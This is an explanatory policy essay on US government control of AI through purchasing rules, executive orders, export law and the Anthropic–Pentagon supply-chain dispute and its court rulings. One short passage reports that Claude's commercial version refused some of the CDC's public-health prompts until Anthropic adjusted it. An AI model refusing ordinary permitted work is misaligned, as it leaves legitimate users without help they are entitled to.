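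Cities set these spending thresholds on the theory that expensive purchases are the risky ones. This theory works badly for AI, because a free transcription tool can expose residents' private information. Three of the seven cities had responded by creating a separate AI review, which could cover free tools too. The sample leans toward large cities that agreed to talk to researchers, so small towns are probably less prepared.

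Albert Sanchez-Graells, whose case against "regulation by contract" came up earlier, thinks better forms and reviews would not be enough. His *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* calls the idea that public buyers can regulate AI a "regulatory hallucination", plausible but wrong. He attacks two assumptions, according to Orla Lynskey's review in the online law journal Jotwell. The first is that a purchasing office can police the department it buys for. The office normally works for that department and loses most of its influence when the contract starts. The second is that the government writes the rules and the vendor follows them. If the government's principles are vague, the practical meaning of "fair" or "safe" comes from the vendor or an industry standard. He would give the job to an independent regulator with power to authorize each deployment.

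Sanchez-Graells based the argument on the UK, where national policy told public bodies to buy AI responsibly but gave them little detail. Lynskey believes the argument also applies elsewhere. The American rules are more specific, and defenders of governing AI through purchasing can point to several efforts to make up for weak buyers. GSA runs USAi, a service where agencies can test major models, and holds monthly staff training meetings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is developing security evaluations that other agencies could use. With a standard contract clause, such as GSA's, each purchasing office also doesn't have to write its own.

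These efforts address the shortage of expertise well but the conflict of roles less well, because GSA describes itself as a "Federal AI enabler" and is under orders to spread the technology it tests. A standard clause also cannot make a purchasing officer confront the department that wants the product.

### How much does federal money matter to an AI company?

In 2025 GSA signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that offered their models to agencies for $1 or less for a year, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. Companies that charge so little must want something other than immediate revenue, which gives agencies some influence. But at that price, threatening to withhold payment puts little pressure on them.

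The Pentagon paid more, giving Anthropic a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, or an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was in the billions by autumn 2025, when the dispute was beginning, so the agreement could have supplied only a small part of it.

Anthropic also sold to the government through other companies' platforms, so the agreement did not account for all its federal sales. It could still afford to lose the Pentagon as a direct customer. The greater threat was that the government would make other customers leave.

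### The Anthropic dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for defense work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those bans were in place. The bans depended on the Pentagon's promise to follow them, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor block a use.

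In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on a new military platform. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two bans, one concerning lethal autonomous weapons and the other surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law predates what AI can now do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

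Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

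OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. After a public backlash, it announced amendments on March 2, including a provision that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

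Anthropic's bans would have applied even to uses the government considered lawful, while OpenAI's limits largely leave the Pentagon to interpret the law. OpenAI may have kept more control in practice, because it says it runs the models only in its own cloud and can update their filters. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement-law scholar who criticized the GSA clause, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the published terms do not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use.

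Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation challenged there, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict. The California court had already stopped the administration from enforcing the wider ban. According to MeriTalk, a government-technology publication, the rulings meant that Anthropic lost Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

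On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation violated the statute. The government's written justification was a four-page memo that relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude in national security systems. The government had since backed away from that claim. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier.

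The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the law requires ill intent, but the majority held that a company's conduct matters, not its motive. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) emphasizes that warning. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the point is a good one.

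The judges' reasoning may apply to other companies too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in that respect than any other such model, so if unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer it stopped trusting.

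On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

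### Should a contract settle such questions?

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) thinks the fight over who was right misses the larger problem. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so limits one company wins do not apply to its competitors. The public often cannot read the terms. OpenAI published excerpts but did not identify the type of agreement, which determines what rights the company has.

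Her third objection is that a company's remedies come too late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that believes the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were "other transactions", a flexible form outside the FAR, under which a company has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. The company might be able to terminate the agreement, but only after the surveillance or strike has happened. Anthropic's position before the dispute supports this objection, since a company that cannot see how its model is used would not know when to complain.

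Tillipman thinks the terms have some value. A contract that merely repeats the law can still give the company a claim of its own if the government breaks it. But she objects that nobody outside the deal has a say in it.

Others argue that an elected government should decide which lawful uses to make of its tools. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said military control belonged to the president and the department, not to a tech company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

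Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, makes the most careful version of this argument. He says a company may refuse to sell on the government's terms, and the government may buy elsewhere. In his view, nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions, and a future president should likewise be free to drop xAI if the company refused to support civil rights enforcement. But Rozenshtein, a law professor, opposed the designation and later filed a brief for Anthropic.

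That seems right, and it also shows the limits of the argument about elected government. The argument justifies replacing Anthropic, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but not barring a defense contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

### Excluding a supplier and persuading one

The government largely succeeded in excluding Anthropic. By September 10, about six months after the designation, the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to its technology chief (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Excluding Anthropic was easier because several other companies sold comparable models and at least one had accepted the terms.

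Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiation but kept the last two, even though it told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In October it asked for a rehearing, despite any business it had lost by then.

OpenAI looks like a better example of persuasion, since it accepted the government's standard. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns, so OpenAI might have signed anyway. It also signed just after seeing the government punish a competitor. Tillipman expects such punishment to make companies accept whatever terms they are offered, even bad ones. OpenAI's changes in March went the other way, adding limits in response to pressure from users and employees.

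Another episode in the California record may be more typical. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for public health work, without a threat or a new rule. As with the Pentagon's demands, the change concerned what one government customer could do with Claude and did not alter the product sold to everyone else.

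## How does purchasing compare with executive orders, and where does each need Congress?

Most rules for purchasing AI carry out an executive order. Trump's order on "woke AI", for example, led to an OMB memo, which led to contract clauses. The useful comparison is therefore among orders that work through contracts, orders that command companies under an existing law, and orders that ask companies to act voluntarily.

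| | Works through contracts | Commands companies | Asks for volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI example | "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Biden's reporting rule, October 2023 | Pre-release review, June 2026 |
| Who is bound | Companies that sign, and often their subcontractors | Every company the underlying statute covers | Agencies only |
| Legal basis | Procurement Act and agencies' contracting powers | A statute that grants the specific power | The president's control of agencies, plus the company's consent |
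| Speed | Weeks for an interim clause, often years for a FAR rule | Days for an order to one company, a year or more for a general rule | 60 days to write the framework |
| Enforcement | Lost contracts, termination, False Claims Act | Penalties in the statute | None |
| Public comment | Required for significant rules, though agencies can sometimes postpone it | Usual for a general rule, absent for an order to one company | None required |
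| Durability | A later president can revoke the order; signed terms last until someone changes them | A later president can revoke the order; the statute stays | Either side can stop at any time |

Contract rules can change very quickly. On March 26, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which restricts diversity programs at federal contractors. The FAR Council, which maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), issued guidance and a new clause on April 17, as Anderson, Arnholt and Barnes report in *FAR Council Moves Quickly on DEI Executive Order* (2026). The clause covered existing contracts as well as new ones, and contractors had to pass it on to subcontractors. But GSA's AI clause took more than six months from first draft to final text, partly because GSA asked for comments and acted on them.

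### Orders addressed to AI developers

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, mostly concerned the government's own work. The main exception was a reporting rule that applied to companies whether or not they sold anything to the government. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

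Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. He could use it to demand information but not to forbid a release, so a developer could have reported alarming test results and released the model anyway. Commerce ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. M-24-18, the purchasing memo from the same period, lasted only ten weeks longer.

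Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, is less demanding. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary 30-day review applies only to these models. The "trusted partners" who get them next are outside organizations that use the early access to strengthen their cyber defenses. The order expressly rules out using its section on these models to create a license or permit for new models.

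The administration finished the framework for these reviews around its August 1 deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) points out that the order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. The White House kept the framework private anyway. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

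The framework's contents are known only through people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did.

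In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026) stresses in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the rules while most smaller and open-source developers had not. The White House had still not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners and objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

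The administration added another voluntary arrangement on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it created no regulatory requirements.

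The government can impose some restrictions on AI without new legislation, although NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported when the June order came out that any regulation would have to come from Congress. Ten days after that order, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone who was not a US national, including those living in the United States, and Anthropic disabled both models. The government did not publish this directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for certain exports.

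The models returned after Anthropic worked with the government on security. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented and legally uncertain. If it is lawful, the president has a much stronger tool than any contract clause, but Congress designed that tool to control exports. Export law does not set a general standard for safe models, and other developers can learn little from a private letter about how to avoid receiving one.

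### How a voluntary review could become compulsory

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), Jessica Tillipman argues that the promise of no licensing matters less than it seems, because the government can require the review of its own suppliers. An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model. Technology leaders objected, partly because they feared that a voluntary review would harden into a license, and the final order cut the period to 30. Tillipman thinks purchasing could harden it anyway, and describes three routes:

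- **Statute.** Congress could write the review into purchasing law, as it did with accessibility in Section 508. It has told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, but that is a different matter from reviewing models before release.
- **Formal executive action.** The president could issue an order that OMB and the agencies turn into contract clauses. The administration has already done this for ideological neutrality, and the Energy Department's version applies to subcontractors at every tier.
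- **Informal contract terms.** An agency could make participation an evaluation factor, or count it when judging whether a bidder is fit to receive a contract. A prime contractor could also demand it from the developer whose model it uses. The Pentagon's first demands on Anthropic in fall 2025 were informal in this sense, before Hegseth made them department policy.

The government has used all three routes for AI but, as far as is publicly known, has not used any of them to make the frontier review mandatory. Informal pressure would be hard to detect because it might appear only as a line in one solicitation.

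Tillipman's best reason for expecting it is that purchasing staff cannot test a frontier model's hacking abilities and would gladly rely on someone else's review. She also cites FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, which began as executive policy and became conditions of sale, and says such frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. But Congress eventually backed both programs. Biden's AI purchasing memos, which Congress did not write into law, lasted about a year or less.

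The framework reportedly excludes open models, so an agency that required every AI supplier to take part would shut those models out. It could avoid this by applying the condition only to models the NSA has designated, but bidders don't know the threshold for designation.

Developers are already cooperating. OpenAI promised early access within days of the order. Tillipman thinks companies cooperate partly because they want federal business and saw what happened to Anthropic. That may be right, but OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the Commerce Department access to models since 2024, well before that dispute. After June 12, they could also fear an export-control letter.

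Tillipman objects to keeping the testing standard secret, though not the test questions, since developers could train their models to pass questions they had seen. A company that lost a contract could challenge the solicitation's terms, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them. She proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish a common method and let accredited outside assessors do the testing, while the NSA supplies classified details of the threats. The center would need more money and a firmer legal basis, both of which have to come from Congress.

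### The June memorandum, and a state version

Three days after the voluntary order, Trump used purchasing much more forcefully. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memo's AI policies. In practice, this means companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The instruction also covers subcontractors.

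The memorandum allows waivers, and Breaking Defense reports that one could cover Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA was using. This exception suggests that a threat to stop buying from a company is weaker when the government has no alternative supplier.

Under the two June documents, a developer may decline to let the government examine a dangerous model before release, but it risks losing its national security contracts if it keeps restricting how the government uses the model afterward.

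California has used its purchasing for different ends. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, from March 2026, asked state agencies to propose certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The state can set terms for its own contracts without authority from the federal Procurement Act. A company that sells to both governments may have to meet conflicting requirements.

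### The limits of "economy and efficiency"

Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act, to set purchasing policy for the whole government. Congress passed it to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying and managing property, and it lets the president prescribe policies needed to carry it out. Courts have disagreed for decades about how much power this gives the president.

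*AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) is the high point of presidential power over purchasing. President Carter had denied contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that did not follow his otherwise voluntary limits on wage and price increases. The limits applied to a company's whole business, not just its federal work. The D.C. Circuit upheld the policy, finding a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency because the government would probably pay less if contractors held down wages and prices. But the judges warned that their ruling did not give the president unlimited power.

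The same court found a limit in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had ordered agencies not to contract with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labor law allowed employers to do that, and the court held that the president could not use contracts to take the right away. The court did not need to decide whether the order promoted efficiency, because the conflict with labor law was enough to invalidate it.

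Judges became more skeptical after President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in 2021. The government argued that fewer sick workers would make contractors more efficient. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the government's own system for buying things, and does not let the president make suppliers more efficient in whatever way he likes. The Fifth and Eleventh said a measure with such wide effects needed clearer permission from Congress. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate but withdrew its decision after Biden ended the policy, which made the case moot.

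Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors split the courts again. In *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), a case about outfitters on federal land, the Tenth Circuit accepted his argument that better pay raises productivity and reduces turnover. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), holding that "economy and efficiency" states the Act's purpose but does not itself grant power. The Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the vaccine mandate, upheld the wage in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Bradford*, and Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025, so the circuits' disagreement remains unresolved.

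### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

The First Amendment adds a separate limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program. That case concerned grants, and courts may give the government more freedom when it buys something for itself. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic also relied on the First Amendment, but it involved punishment for public criticism.

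A lawsuit over the contractor diversity order tests both limits. Groups of diversity officers, professors and minority contractors sued on April 20, 2026, arguing that the order violates their freedom of speech and association. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they also argue that one provision is not closely enough connected to economy and efficiency. That provision treats compliance as material to payment, which would expose contractors to liability under the False Claims Act. Duke Law's *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education et al. v. Trump* lists the case as still in litigation.

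The outcome matters for AI because the Energy Department also made its neutrality clause material to payment. The threat of enforcement is real. In April the Justice Department announced its first False Claims Act settlement over diversity programs, with IBM, according to Arnold & Porter's *State AGs File Suit to Block Agency Actions Implementing DEI Executive Order* (2026).

In June about 20 states and the District of Columbia, which are themselves federal contractors, filed another suit. They are challenging the FAR Council's guidance and clause but not the order, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The states say the council skipped the public comment that procurement law requires and wrote terms too vague to enforce. If they win, the contract route's three-week turnaround will look like less of an advantage.

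The government has had some success with more careful wording. In February the Fourth Circuit threw out an injunction against Trump's earlier diversity orders because the required certification covered only compliance with existing antidiscrimination law. The National Law Review notes that contractors can still sue if officials apply the certification to lawful speech. An AI clause that requires vendors to follow existing law should be easier to defend than one that creates a new duty.

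### A narrow AI term and a broad one

Suppose the president requires every AI vendor to encrypt government data, keep it separate from other customers' data and report breaches. These rules are clearly connected to economy and efficiency, since breaches are expensive and the government is protecting its own information. They also fit the Sixth Circuit's narrower reading, because they concern what the government is buying. Under *Nebraska v. Su* the president would need authority from somewhere else, but federal information-security law already makes agencies responsible for protecting their data, including data that contractors hold. The rules would raise few First Amendment problems.

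Suppose the president requires any company that sells AI to the government to run safety tests on every model it trains, including models the government will never use. *Kahn* offers some support for this, because Carter's wage and price limits also covered a contractor's whole business. The government might argue that a developer's models share code, staff and security systems, so carelessness with one endangers the others. *Reich* may not block the requirement, since Congress has passed no AI law that protects a developer's right to skip the tests.

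The vaccine cases are a much bigger obstacle. A court following them would probably view an AI purchasing rule as a general safety policy attached to a purchase, and would ask why Congress had not authorized it. The First Amendment risk would depend on what the rule requires. A duty to test whether a model can help make bioweapons mostly regulates conduct, whereas a duty to publish statements about risk, or to change what a model tells private customers, comes closer to controlling speech outside the contract.

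A president could get wide effects with less legal risk by requiring tests only on the model the government is buying. The government would have an ordinary buyer's reason to require them, and private customers who use the same model would also benefit. But the tests would not cover a developer's unreleased models, which may be more capable than the ones it sells.

### What still needs a statute

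A developer that does not sell to the government, directly or through another supplier, is not bound by the government's contract clauses. Existing statutes let the president impose requirements on it for limited purposes, such as collecting information or controlling exports, but none generally requires it to test a model before releasing it in the United States. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that under the June order companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

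Purchasing rules and executive orders also cannot govern most private uses of AI. GSA can set terms for a model that helps an agency screen job applicants, but those terms do not apply to a supermarket chain that uses the same model. Civil rights and consumer laws still apply to the chain. The president can use an executive order to direct officials to enforce those laws more strictly, but not to add a duty to explain the model's recommendation to a rejected applicant.

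Neither method can easily give that applicant a new right to sue. The June order disclaims any enforceable right, as executive orders usually do, and a federal contract generally gives rights only to the parties. Money recovered under the False Claims Act does not go to the person the system harmed.

In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill of more than 250 pages that would fill some of these gaps. It would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, publish transparency reports and report incidents, and it would protect whistleblowers, according to the consultancy EY. That month, OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing by the Commerce Department's center, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

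A statute would also be harder to undo. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule on his first day in office, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature.
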